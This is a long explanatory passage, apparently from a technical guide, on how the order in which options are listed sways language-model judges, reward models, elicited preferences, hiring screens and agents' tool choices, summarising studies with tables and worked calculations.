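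Balanced data does not directly penalize a reward model for contradicting itself. If the model gets a pair right in one order and wrong in the other, it still earns half the possible reward. Whitehouse and colleagues trained one version on a single random order of each pair and another on both orders. On questions with checkable answers, both versions changed their verdicts on about 37% of pairs when the answers were swapped, down from 44% before training.

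Jia and colleagues' reward model at first favored the second answer. Reinforcement learning on balanced pairs brought the share of verdicts for the first answer close to 50%, but this share still varied between batches of training examples. The researchers therefore gave less credit for correct verdicts that chose the more frequently chosen position in their batch. If 60 of 100 verdicts in a batch favor the first answer, a correct verdict for a first answer counts 0.8 times as much as usual (40/50), and a correct verdict for a second answer counts 1.2 times as much (60/50). This made the share steadier, but a model can choose each position equally often and still change many of its verdicts when the answers are swapped.

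### Keeping only verdicts that hold in both orders

A developer can also have the model judge each pair of answers in both orders and discard verdicts that change. Jia and colleagues did this to choose their first training examples. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which favored the first answer about 60% of the time, 1,000 pairs with known preferences and kept the 500 it judged correctly in both orders. For one kind of training, Xu and colleagues use a pair of answers only if Rubric-ARM picks the same winner in both orders. For another, they average the two verdicts, so an answer scores 1 if it wins in both orders, 0.5 if it wins in one and 0 if it wins in neither.

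Filtering stops position alone from deciding a label, but it requires twice as many verdicts and leaves fewer usable pairs. In the invented example, if the two verdicts on a pair are independent, both are right 54% of the time (0.9 × 0.6) and both are wrong 4% of the time (0.1 × 0.4). The developer discards the other 42% of pairs, but 93% of the remaining labels are right, compared with 75% for single verdicts in random order.

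Ulusan and colleagues' results allow the same calculation for real models, including Selene 1 70B, a model trained specifically as a judge:

| Model | Right, averaged over both orders | Same proof wins in both orders | Right among those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77% | 65% | 92% |
| Selene 1 70B | 55% | 78% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 52% | 14% | 67% |

Filtering helps Claude a lot because most of its errors disappear when the order changes. It barely helps Selene. Selene is more consistent than Claude, but on 34% of pairs it picks the wrong proof in both orders, so swapping the answers can't expose the error.

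Qwen2.5-Math-7B is an extreme case. It gave the same answer in both orders on 98.4% of pairs and was never right in both. Ulusan and colleagues conclude that it consistently selects the wrong proof, but if that were true, a developer could get a nearly perfect judge by reversing its verdicts. It seems more likely that the model gave unusable replies, which the scoring counted as errors.

### Rewarding consistency

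Filtering leaves the reward model unchanged. Whitehouse and colleagues tried to make theirs less sensitive to order by giving it a reward of 1 only when it picks the right answer in both orders. A model that always picks the first answer earns half the possible reward under ordinary training on balanced pairs, but nothing under this rule.

With the new reward, the model changed its verdict on 29% of the checkable pairs when the answers were swapped, down from 37%. The share it judged correctly in both orders rose from 39% to 44%, but its accuracy in a single order barely changed, so the gain came from fewer contradictions rather than better judgment overall. A much larger Llama model, trained on both orders without this reward, changed its verdict on 22% of pairs, so size made more difference than the reward did.

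This rule requires pairs in which the developer knows which answer is better. For mathematics, Whitehouse and colleagues paired correct solutions with ones that reached the wrong result. For general requests, the worse answer was a model's response to a distorted version of the request. A reward only for choosing the same answer in both orders would not need such pairs, but a model could earn it by always choosing the longer answer.

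*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses no human labels and rewards agreement between repeated runs rather than between orders. Its reward model judges each pair eight times. The new label combines the balance of those verdicts with the labels from earlier rounds, and each run earns a reward for matching it. Runs that match can also earn a small bonus if their written critiques resemble those of the other runs. If the order stayed fixed, a model that always chose the first answer could earn the full reward for its verdicts.

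The method reduced order sensitivity. Liang and colleagues measured how often a small Qwen model was right in both orders, averaged over two benchmarks. Their method raised this share from 59.9% to 65.2%, while ordinary reinforcement learning on human labels raised it to 61.3%. Only part of the rise reflects better judgment in general. On RewardBench, one of the two benchmarks, accuracy in a single order rose 1.7 points, from 78.6% to 80.3%, while accuracy in both orders rose 4.5 points, from 69.7% to 74.2%. The gap between the two measures therefore shrank from 8.9 points to 6.1.

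## A car or $3,000, and whether an order effect shows indifference

When a judge contradicts itself about which proof is correct, one of its verdicts is wrong. A reversal is harder to interpret when the question is what a model itself prefers, because there is no known correct answer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o whether it would prefer to receive $3,000 or a car, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". It replied "A" in both orders, so it chose whichever option was listed first. When they raised the amount to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they cut the amount to $1,000, it chose the car in both orders.

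Mazeika and colleagues infer that GPT-4o has a sensible preference between cars and money, and that it is indifferent between a car and $3,000. The prompt doesn't let it say so, and they call "always pick A" a learned strategy for expressing indifference, much as a survey respondent with no opinion might tick the first box. If they are right, the order effect is a harmless way of breaking ties, but if GPT-4o prefers one of the two, always picking A means it takes the option it ranks lower half the time.

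### How forced choices become utilities

The car question comes from a much larger project. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. In most experiments they sent each prompt ten times, and they showed each pair in both orders. Researchers still use their wording. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), for example, uses one version of the prompt that tells the model to answer immediately with a letter and another that lets it reason first.

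To turn the answers into utilities, Mazeika and colleagues use a *random utility model*. It treats the value of an outcome as a number that varies from one occasion to the next, and assumes that the chooser takes whichever outcome has the higher value at that moment. In their version, the value of outcome x follows a bell curve with average μ(x) and variance σ²(x), independently of the other outcomes. The chance that x beats y is then

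P(x beats y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50%, 1 into 84% and 2 into 98%. A computer searches for the averages and variances that best match all the recorded choices. The researchers then check how well these predict comparisons that they left out of the fit. Good predictions suggest that a single scale of value lies behind the choices.

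The formula has no term for order. Between a car and $3,000, GPT-4o always picks whichever is listed first, so fitting the formula to only one order would put the first option's utility far above the other's. Averaging the two orders gives 50%, which the formula can produce only if the two options have equal average utility, so a pair decided entirely by order is treated as a tie.

Mazeika and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence for reading an order effect as indifference. Across many models, utilities fitted to choices averaged over both orders predicted held-out comparisons much better than utilities fitted without averaging. And in pairs where a model did not settle on one outcome, GPT-4o often leaned toward "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned strongly toward "B". Each model leaned the same way across its uncertain pairs, as one would expect from a fixed habit. Order effects were also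 rarer in larger models.

### A bonus for the first option

Another explanation fits the car example equally well. Suppose GPT-4o slightly prefers the car to $3,000, but whichever option comes first gets a bonus. If the bonus outweighs the slight preference, GPT-4o answers "A" in both orders. The car is worth much less than $10,000 and much more than $1,000, so the preference outweighs the bonus at those amounts. The bonus is the order term, b, that Cai and colleagues estimate for judges.

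For example, let the preference for the car be 1 in log-odds, which would make the model take it 73% of the time without any order effect, and let the bonus be 4. The table compares this with two kinds of indifference:

| Explanation | Takes the car when it comes first | Takes the car when the money comes first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference, always answers "A" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| No preference, answers at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
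| Slight preference for the car, large bonus for the first option | 99% | 5% | 52% |

With ten runs in each order, the model in the last row would answer "A" all 20 times in 58% of experiments. A researcher who saw only its replies could mistake it for the model in the first row.

The better fit after averaging over both orders also can't show that a model has no preference between two options when order drives its choice. A bonus for the first option helps the car in one order and the money in the other, so averaging largely cancels it whether the underlying preference is weak or absent. Utilities that ignore order should therefore predict better in both cases. The better fit is still good evidence that models have preferences about content that order effects obscure.

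Exact indifference would also be something of a coincidence, since $3,000 is just a round number that the researchers picked. Adding $100 would test it. A model that is exactly indifferent between the car and $3,000, and prefers more money to less, should take $3,100 over the car in both orders. If it still answers "A" both times, it can't be exactly indifferent at both amounts. One could reply that "indifferent" only means that the difference is too small to matter. But then someone has to show that it is small, and a large bonus can hide a fairly large preference. (The next section describes an experiment that separates weak preference from indifference.)

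### A life or $30

In an online exchange about *Utility Engineering*, a commenter reran some of the experiments with the researchers' code and found strong position effects in GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, on every question the commenter checked by hand. A more troubling example was a choice between $30 and a person being saved from a terminal illness. When the life came first, the model chose the $30 with 68% probability. When the $30 came first, it chose the life with 99.999% probability. Its most likely answer was "B" both times, which on the indifference reading would mean that the model values a life and $30 equally.

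GPT-4o mini's probabilities suggest that it does have a preference. If it had none and simply used "B" as a placeholder, "B" should be about equally likely in both orders, but the log-odds of "B" were 0.75 in one order and 11.5 in the other. If position adds a fixed bonus to the log-odds, the calculation used earlier for judges gives a preference of 5.4 for saving the life and a bonus of 6.1 for the second option. Without the bonus, the model would save the life more than 99% of the time, whereas averaging its choices over the two orders gives only 66%.

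The paper's first author replied that GPT-4o mini chose the life more than 95% of the time when he tried the prompt. When the commenter tried again, the model sometimes chose the money about 60% of the time and sometimes chose the life about 90% of the time. The size of the order effect is therefore uncertain, but combined with the commenter's figure for the reversed order, all these results imply a strong preference for the life.

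The author also defended the indifference reading, comparing the models to people who always pick "A" when they don't mind which option they get. He added that models tend to rationalize their choices afterwards, so an indifferent model won't always report that it is indifferent. The commenter had suggested giving the favored position a utility of its own, and guessed it would be "worth" many dollars or lives. After the reply, the commenter doubted that this was a good idea and said the argument about expressing neutrality made a lot of sense.

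The commenter mainly objected to the wording. When asked to explain its choice of the $30, GPT-4o mini treated the options as two pieces of news, and its explanation did not seem to account for the fact that taking the money meant letting someone die. The author confirmed that the question was meant to compare news and that the prompt did not present the options as mutually exclusive. When the commenter spelled out that the person would die if the model took the money, it chose the life more than 99.9% of the time in either order. Clarifying the question removed the order effect, which suggests that the effect did not show a settled indifference between a life and $30.

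### Order effects when options are close in value

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested how order effects depend on the gap between two options. Buchanan and Foster asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios, each with a stated expected return and standard deviation (how widely returns vary). Seven of the models are open-weight, which means anyone can download and inspect them, so Buchanan and Foster could read the log-odds of "A" over "B" directly. They showed pairs in both orders to separate preference from position, as in the GPT-4o mini calculation.

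Some pairs contained the same portfolio twice, so there was nothing to prefer. Most models still named the same letter almost every time. GPT-4o, for example, put about 99.5% of its probability on one letter, while Llama 3.1 8B split its probability about 58% to 42%. Indifference therefore usually does produce "always A" or "always B", as Mazeika and colleagues supposed, but this doesn't show that a model that always answers A is always indifferent.

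For portfolios that differed, Buchanan and Foster counted how often the open-weight models chose the same position in both orders:

| Pair of portfolios | Same position chosen in both orders | Average strength of preference (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| One has a higher return and less risk | 0% | 6.1 |
| One has a higher return but more risk | 14% | 4.2 |
| Equal according to the fitted utilities | 42% | 1.8 |

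Position decides close calls, as both explanations predict. But even in the last row, the models' average preference was strong enough to produce an 86% choice rate without any bonus. Preferences were probably weaker than this average in the pairs that position decided. The fitted utilities only approximate each model's preferences, so a model may still prefer one of two portfolios with equal fitted utility. Buchanan and Foster write that position matters only when the portfolios are exactly the same, and so has no economic consequence. That claim seems hard to reconcile with their figure of 14% for ordinary trade-offs between risk and return.

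Their estimates can also be used to measure the effect of position in terms of expected return, much as the commenter had proposed. The portfolios' returns ranged from 2% to 18%. For Llama 3.1 70B, coming first was worth about as much as 4 extra percentage points of expected return, which can override differences that an investor would care about. Gemma 4 31B favored the second option, but only by the equivalent of about 0.4 points.

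The bonus also varied with the pairs. Qwen 3 8B favored the first option on the main set of portfolios but the second on ten randomly drawn sets, so its order effect doesn't look like a fixed way of expressing "I don't mind". The effect persisted when Buchanan and Foster let four models reason before answering. The bonus for the first option grew in three of them, and Qwen 3 8B switched to favoring the second.

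Order matters even more in some newer models. Yazan (2026), in *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, asked four models which of two qualities a future update should improve, such as honesty or pride. The study covered all 496 pairs of 32 qualities, each in both orders and under eight versions of the question. Among pairs with a clear winner, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its choice on 46% when the options swapped places, Qwen3.8-27B on 44%, Gemma 4 31B on 20% and GPT-5.6 Terra on 19%.

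The models answered each version only once per order, so some of these reversals are random. Yazan also reports a position bias score, which is 0 if position makes no difference and 1 if the model always takes the same position. Claude's score of 0.45 is close to its reversal rate, which suggests that nearly all its reversals favored one position. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.07, so its reversals toward each position mostly canceled out, as random ones would.

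If a reversal shows indifference, Claude Sonnet 5 has no preference on nearly half the pairs, more than twice as many as GPT-5.6 Terra. But the same reversal rates could also arise if Claude's preferences are as strong as Terra's and it gives a larger bonus to an option for its position.

Yazan counts each reversal as a tie and gives both qualities half a win. This stops position from creating a false winner, but it pulls scores toward 50%. For example, a quality that wins 90% of its consistent comparisons scores only 72% if 46% of all its comparisons are ties. Two models with the same preferences can therefore get quite different scores. Very high and very low scores are more reliable because they leave little room for ties. Pride scored 9.7% on average, and since every tie adds half a win, at most about 19% of its comparisons can have been ties.

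### When one ranking is not enough

An even split can also come from strong preferences that conflict. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tests whether a single ranking plus random noise can explain a model's choices. The "orderings" in the title are preference rankings, not the order in which options are listed. Seven open-weight models compared 50 items on each of four topics: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life.

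Suppose a model picks x over y 70% of the time and y over z 80%. If its choices come from one ranking, with the same amount of noise for every item, it must pick x over z at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule more often than chance could explain, even when Chawla and colleagues looked at one list order and one prompt wording at a time. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

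Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several consistent rankings and draws on one of them for each answer. In most cases, a mixture of up to five rankings predicted choices on pairs left out of the fit at least as well as a single ranking did. The gains were largest on the moral dilemmas and half-lives. Some models needed only one ranking, as Gemma 4 31B did on the moral dilemmas. Differences between rankings can also reflect confusion about a fact rather than different values. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third by population in one ranking and 41st in another.

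The result counts against simple models of preference, but it doesn't quite rule out the version that Mazeika and colleagues use, which allows some outcomes to be noisier than others. In that version, the rule can fail even when the outcomes have a single ranking. Suppose three outcomes have average values of 2, 1 and 0. If the first has a standard deviation of 10 and the others 0.1, the second beats the third almost every time, but the first beats the third only 58% of the time.

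A model that follows each of two opposite rankings half the time would choose the car in half its runs, whichever option came first. GPT-4o, however, always chose the first option. A researcher can see this difference by looking at each order separately, but averaged over both orders, each model chooses the car 50% of the time.

### Letting the model answer "equal" or "depends"

One way to test whether a model is indifferent is to offer indifference as an answer. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied how 24 models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. Some questions were about which of two values matters more in the abstract. Others described a dilemma in which each possible action favored different values. In the forced format the model had to pick a side, while in the expanded format it could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends".

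In the expanded format, the models gave neutral answers to between 48% and 100% of the abstract questions. The forced format would have recorded each of these answers as a preference. Mahajan and colleagues dropped the neutral answers and ranked the values using the remaining ones. They measured how well the ranking from the abstract questions matched the ranking from the dilemmas, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

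For Llama 3.1 405B, this correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when only the abstract questions allowed neutral answers, and it rose for other models too. The answers that weren't neutral presumably reflected stronger preferences, and these predicted what the models chose in the dilemmas. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few clear choices remained to give a stable ranking.

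"Depends" also means something different from "equal". Someone who wants to know the car's age and condition before answering has not judged it to be worth $3,000. Averaging a forced choice over both orders can produce a tie in either case. If Mazeika and colleagues are right, models should answer "equal" mainly on the pairs where their forced choice changes with the order. A researcher could check this by asking about the same pairs in both formats.

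A model that never answers "equal" may still be indifferent, because models sometimes choose an option even when they could decline. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) includes selection problems that offer "none of the above" as an answer. When no option was valid, GPT-5.2 gave this answer 61% of the time and Claude 4.5 Sonnet only 3%. No model gave it when a valid option existed. These problems test whether a model detects an impossible task, which is different from having no preference, but they show that a model may keep choosing when it should decline.

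### What averaged choices reveal about a model's values

Position alone can't produce a ranking once a researcher averages a model's answers over both orders. A model that always answered "A" would tie on every pair, so every outcome would get the same utility. The rankings that Mazeika and colleagues found must therefore come largely from content. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the rankings also stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions into other languages or replaced "A" and "B" with other labels. If a model repeatedly picks the same outcome in both orders, we can reasonably conclude that it prefers that outcome when asked in this way.

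A result near 50% supports much less. It may come from indifference, a weak preference outweighed by a large position bonus, conflicting rankings, or a question that is unclear to the model. Researchers can narrow down the cause by publishing the results for each order separately, with the model's log-odds where available.

The sizes of utility gaps are also less reliable than the ranking. Suppose a model gives the first option a bonus of 4 in log-odds, and prefers one outcome to a second by 2 and to a third by 6. Averaging over both orders gives win rates of 56% and 94%. If the variances in the random utility formula sum to 1, these win rates correspond to utility gaps of 0.15 and 1.56, so a preference that is three times as strong appears about ten times as strong.

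This matters for the paper's most striking claims, such as that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Such a ratio depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as their order. It also depends on the wording, since the differences that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed between nationalities and religions became much smaller when the commenter made explicit who would die under each option. The choices are also all answers to short hypothetical questions, so they are weak evidence of what a model would do if real lives depended on its decision.

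## Job candidates and paint colours whose order overrides a preference

A model that picks whichever option comes first may be indifferent between the options, which is how some researchers interpret GPT-4o's choice between a car and $3,000. It may also have a preference that is too weak to overcome its bias toward the first option. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) try to distinguish these cases by repeating the same choice hundreds of times with the model's randomness turned up.

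The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, which were small for their time and are now old. The models had to choose the strongest job candidate, or the best paint color for a child's room, from two or three options. The résumés covered four professions: mechanical engineer, registered nurse, journalist and real estate agent. Résumés and colors each came in four tiers of quality, and each comparison used options from a single tier, in every possible order. The colors had no letter or number labels, so reordering them changed only their positions. The résumés had the headings "Candidate 1" and "Candidate 2", so reordering them also changed their numbers.

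### First place for good options, later places for poor ones

All three models tended to favor the first option when the options were good and a later one when they were poor. This table gives the share of comparisons in which each model chose the first of two résumés, with its randomness turned up:

| Model | Best | Good | Mediocre | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 23% | 3% | 0% |
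| Claude 3 Haiku | 63% | 11% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 82% | 83% | 8% | 0% |

Each pair appeared equally often in both orders, so a model that ignored order would choose the first option about 50% of the time. The shift was similar for colours, but not always at the same tier. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first colour in the top two tiers, but the first résumé only in the top tier.

With three options, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku sometimes favoured the middle one. At its least random setting, GPT-4o-mini always chose the middle of three off-whites. Llama 3 8B never chose the middle of three fairly good colours and chose the first and last equally often.

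Yin and colleagues suggest that a model may compare each option with an implicit standard from its training data, though they can't see how this would explain the pull toward the middle. They also propose using the order effect as a clue to quality. A strong lean toward the first option would suggest that both are good. This seems risky because the turning point differs between models. Given two résumés from the Good tier, Llama's lean would suggest strong candidates, while GPT-4o-mini's would suggest weak ones.

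### Using temperature to find a hidden preference

A language model gives every possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature, the randomness setting mentioned earlier for judges, is a number T that divides the scores before this conversion. At T = 1 the model samples from its ordinary probabilities. Lower temperatures make the most likely word even more likely. If only two words are possible and the model picks one of them 60% of the time at T = 1, it picks that word 69% of the time at T = 0.5 and practically always at T = 0.

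Yin and colleagues use two temperatures to sort a model's preference for option y over option x into three classes. They show both orders equally often and count how often y wins overall:

| Class | Share won by y at T = 0 | Share won by y at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust preference for y | About 100% | Above 50% |
| Fragile preference for y | About 50% | Above 50% |
| Indifference | About 50% | 50% |

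An example of a fragile preference is a model that values x at 5 and y at 5.1 but adds a bonus of 0.2 to whichever comes first. With no random noise in its choices, the model picks x when x comes first (5.2 against 5.1) and y when y comes first (5.3 against 5), so these two choices don't reveal which option it values more.

The preference for y shows up if we add random noise, spread evenly between −0.4 and 0.4, to the value of the first option. When x comes first, y wins only if the noise is below −0.1, which happens 37.5% of the time. When y comes first, it wins unless the noise is below −0.3, so it wins 87.5% of the time. Over both orders, y wins 62.5% of the time. If the model valued both options at 5, the first would win 75% of the time in either order, and each option would win half the time overall.

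### Preferences behind apparent ties

At temperature 0, all twelve color pairs (one for each model and tier) looked like ties, because the models chose the same position at least 98% of the time. At temperature 1, with 600 runs per pair, eight of the twelve showed a statistically significant preference. GPT-4o-mini, for example, chose Gentle Coral over Buttercream Yellow in 56% of runs. At temperature 0 it would still choose the yellow whenever the yellow came first, so the order was distorting a preference rather than breaking a tie.

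The 56% also understates the preference. Given that the model chose the first color 89% of the time, the 56% implies that it chose Gentle Coral roughly 95% of the time when that color was listed first and 17% when it was listed second. The model would choose Gentle Coral about 66% of the time if order had no effect, by the calculation used earlier for judges.

Three of the eight colour preferences were beyond reasonable doubt, with splits from 61–39 to 65–35. The other five ranged from 54–46 to 56–44, and one of these is doubtful. The reported p-values for colours fit a one-sided test, which is suitable only when researchers predict the direction of a preference in advance. Under a two-sided test, which fits the résumé figures, seven of the eight colour pairs remain significant. Five of the twelve résumé pairs showed a preference, and the strongest was Llama's 66–34 split between two Mediocre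 candidates.

These counts don't show how often order overrides preferences in general, because Yin and colleagues picked pairs in which neither option consistently won. "Inferior" means only that the model ranks an option lower. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, preferred black to hot pink for a child's room.

The test is better at finding preferences than at establishing indifference. Claude 3 Haiku chose the second of two Weak résumés every time, even at T = 1, so each résumé won exactly half the comparisons regardless of any preference the model had between them. In the earlier example of a slight preference for the car, a position bonus of 4 in log-odds left the car with 52% of the choices. A bonus of 6 would leave it with 50.3%, which would almost certainly be indistinguishable from 50% in 600 runs, so the model would count as indifferent.

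Researchers can't run the full test on some recent models. For example, OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, warns that Claude Sonnet 5 ignores temperature settings. Researchers can still ask the question repeatedly in each order at the model's default temperature, and use the most common answer in each order to estimate what the model would answer at T = 0.

### Order effects in newer models

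Larger models are sometimes less sensitive to order. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 chose the same position in both orders for 56% of pairs of summaries, while the largest did so for 18%. But Claude 4 Sonnet, a much larger model than Claude 3 Haiku, was still sensitive to order when Yin and colleagues repeated the two-color test on it. Sonnet chose the first color 91% of the time in the top tier and 2% in the bottom tier.

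The best evidence that order can favor a worse candidate comes from Roy, Majumdar and Deb's *Can AI Judge You?* (2026). They edited résumés to make some stronger than others, for example by deleting a software engineer's database experience or adding a skill the employer wanted. Four recent open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra, compared the résumés at temperature 0. All four picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second. When it came first, DeepSeek and Nemotron picked it less than half the time.

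Roy and colleagues conclude that these two models were more likely to pick the weaker résumé in that order. But the models could also declare a tie, so ties may account for part of the shortfall. When the models chose from four candidates, the strongest did best when listed last and worse the closer it was to the top.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found a much smaller effect in five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models ranked four applications for a job, a loan or urgent medical care. When the applications varied in quality, being listed first improved an applicant's rank by an average of 0.11 places. Roy and colleagues used different models and a different task, so the smaller effect doesn't necessarily show that models have improved.

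Employers may also have far more than four applicants. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) gave models up to 160 options in tasks unrelated to hiring. As the lists grew, the models increasingly chose options near the top, although the correct answers were spread evenly. Tests with reversed numbering suggested that the options' positions caused this shift, not their numbers.

### Names and gender

A candidate's name is a label too. Yin and colleagues attached the same résumés to different names, all common among white Americans, to limit cues about race. If names had no effect, each of the 30 names would have won about 32 times in comparisons of three candidates. With Claude 3 Haiku, Christopher Taylor won 62 times and Nicole Harris 8. The model also chose Christopher Taylor over Andrew Harris in 82 of 128 direct comparisons. By the definition of invariance, this is a defect like any other label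 effect, because swapping the names changes who gets the job without changing the work described in either résumé.

GPT-4o-mini chose each name almost equally often, which Yin and colleagues take as a sign of little name bias. But its choices were more even than random choices would normally be, and a strong order effect can produce that evenness while hiding a name bias. The researchers showed each trio of candidates in all six orders, so a model that always picked the middle candidate would choose every name equally often, even if it strongly preferred some names.

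The same problem affects the finding that order mattered more than gender. In comparisons between a man and a woman at T = 1, GPT-4o-mini chose the candidate in the position it usually favoured 93% of the time and the woman about 55%, so order clearly decided more of its choices. But women won 67% of comparisons between Good résumés, where the order effect was weaker. They won exactly half of those between Weak résumés, where the second candidate always won. When Claude 3 Haiku compared Best résumés, gender outweighed order, because women won 71% of the time and the first candidate won 55%.

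In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) compared the effects of candidates' order and gender in 22 models and 70 occupations. The models chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time and the candidate with a woman's name 56.9% of the time. When Rozado replaced men's names with "Candidate A" and women's with "Candidate B", the models chose A 52.3% of the time. This apparent slight bias toward men disappeared once each label stood for men and women equally often.

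*Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) notes that findings on gender and race vary widely between studies. They also vary between models. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), Claude 3 Haiku answered yes for female candidates 5.8 percentage points more often than for male ones, the largest gap in women's favor among 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini showed no detectable gap. Roy and colleagues found no overall effect of surnames associated with India's protected castes and tribes.

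### When two candidates are equally good

Yin and colleagues call tie-breaking by position "relatively harmless" because the chooser gets an equally good option either way. That is true for someone choosing paint and for an employer, but not for the job candidates. Suppose Adams and Young are equally strong and apply to the same 100 employers. Every employer lists applicants alphabetically and asks a model that always picks the first of two strong candidates, as GPT-4o-mini did. Adams gets all 100 offers and Young gets none.

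An employer could defend some fixed rules, such as giving the job to whoever applied first, if it announced them beforehand. It would be harder to defend a rule that nobody chose and that favors the first of two strong candidates but the second of two weak ones.

Shuffling the list solves this problem. Yin and colleagues object that shuffling only randomizes which option benefits from the bias, but equally good candidates should have equal chances, and shuffling gives them that. Employers can also let the model declare a tie and then draw lots. When Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, their five models declared a tie for every set of applications that differed only in names or an irrelevant detail such as a hobby.

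### What shuffling and averaging can correct

Shuffling helps a candidate much less when they are only slightly better, as with the close questions in the earlier comparison of two models. If two options have values of 5 and 5.1 and there is no noise, the better one wins only half the time in random order.

Yin and colleagues also say that averaging can't reliably correct order effects. The objection holds for averaging final verdicts at T = 0, where a model that always picks the first option, as GPT-4o did with the car and $3,000, produces a tie. But their own test also averages over orders, because it counts wins at T = 1 across equal numbers of runs in each order. In the example with noise, 100 runs split equally between the two orders would give the better option a majority more than 99% of the time.

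Averaging a model's probabilities across both orders preserves how much likelier one option was, which is lost when only the verdicts are combined. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B compare pairs of answers in both orders, with ties allowed. On RewardBench, the model was right 56.7% of the time when they combined its two final verdicts, counting a tie as half right, and 73.1% of the time when they averaged the probabilities first and then took the most likely verdict. The two methods agree whenever both orders give the same verdict, so the whole gain came from pairs on which the model's verdict changed with the order.

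Averaging over orders can't remove a bias tied to the candidate, such as one based on a name. If a model favours the name Christopher Taylor, it will do so in both orders, and the average will still include that bias. The employer also has to remove the names or swap them between résumés.

An employer can avoid order effects by having the model score each résumé alone. Roy and colleagues found that scores from 0 to 100 reflected differences in qualifications better than yes-or-no verdicts did. However, the cutoff score that best matched a model's own shortlisting decisions ranged from 53 to 73 across models, so an employer that changes models has to set the cutoff again.

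## Agents choosing between equivalent tools and sellers

An *agent* here is a language model that gets things done by calling *tools*, which are outside programs such as a weather service or an email sender. Several companies often offer tools that do the same job, and many charge for every request. An agent may need a weather forecast or a translation thousands of times a day, so a slight tendency in how it picks tools can decide which company gets paid.

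### What the agent sees

A model normally can't inspect a tool's code or test it before choosing. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual process. A search program finds a few tools whose descriptions resemble the user's request. The software adds information about them to the model's prompt, and the model picks one and writes its inputs.

Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, the model receives each tool's name, its description, its parameters (the inputs it accepts), and the name of the server that hosts it (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026, *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*). An email tool might have the name "send_email", the description "Sends an email", and the parameters "to", "subject" and "body". Li and colleagues found 169 tools named "send_email" in public directories, with 78 different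 sets of parameters among them.

When an agent chooses a tool, it can judge what the tool does only from what the provider wrote about it. A name or description may therefore be an arbitrary label, a useful clue or an advertisement.

### Measuring how uneven the choices are

Blankenstein and colleagues assembled ten groups of five services, such as five weather forecasters, and wrote 100 requests for each group that all five services could answer. Each model handled every request five times, making 500 choices per group. Between runs, they rotated the list (ABCDE, then BCDEA, and so on) so that every service came first once.

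They then measured how far the choices were from an even split. If there are K services and P(i) is the share of choices that went to service i, the distance is

½ × ( |P(1) − 1/K| + … + |P(K) − 1/K| )

The same formula works for positions, with P(1) as the share of choices that went to whichever service came first. Here is an invented split:

| | Shares of the 500 choices | Distance from an even split |
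|---|---|---|
| By service (A to E) | 60%, 20%, 10%, 5%, 5% | 0.40 |
| By position (first to fifth) | 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 10% | 0.25 |

The services' shares differ from 20% by 40, 0, 10, 15 and 15 points. Half the sum of these differences is 40 points, so 40% of the choices would have to go to a different service to make the split even. With five services the maximum is 80 points (0.8), which a model reaches by always choosing the same service or always choosing the same position.

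Blankenstein and colleagues tested seven models, most of them now old, and averaged the distances over the ten groups:

| Model | Distance by service | Distance by position |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 |

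DeepSeek's 0.504 is what a model would score if one position took 70% of its choices and the other four shared the rest equally.

In most groups, a model strongly favored either one service or certain positions. Blankenstein and colleagues conclude that models rely more on position when no service clearly dominates. But some of this pattern comes from the design of the test. Because each service's place in the list rotates, a model that always picks service A must pick every position equally often, which gives it a position score of zero. Experiments that change how much the tools differ provide better evidence.

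### Position as a tie-breaker

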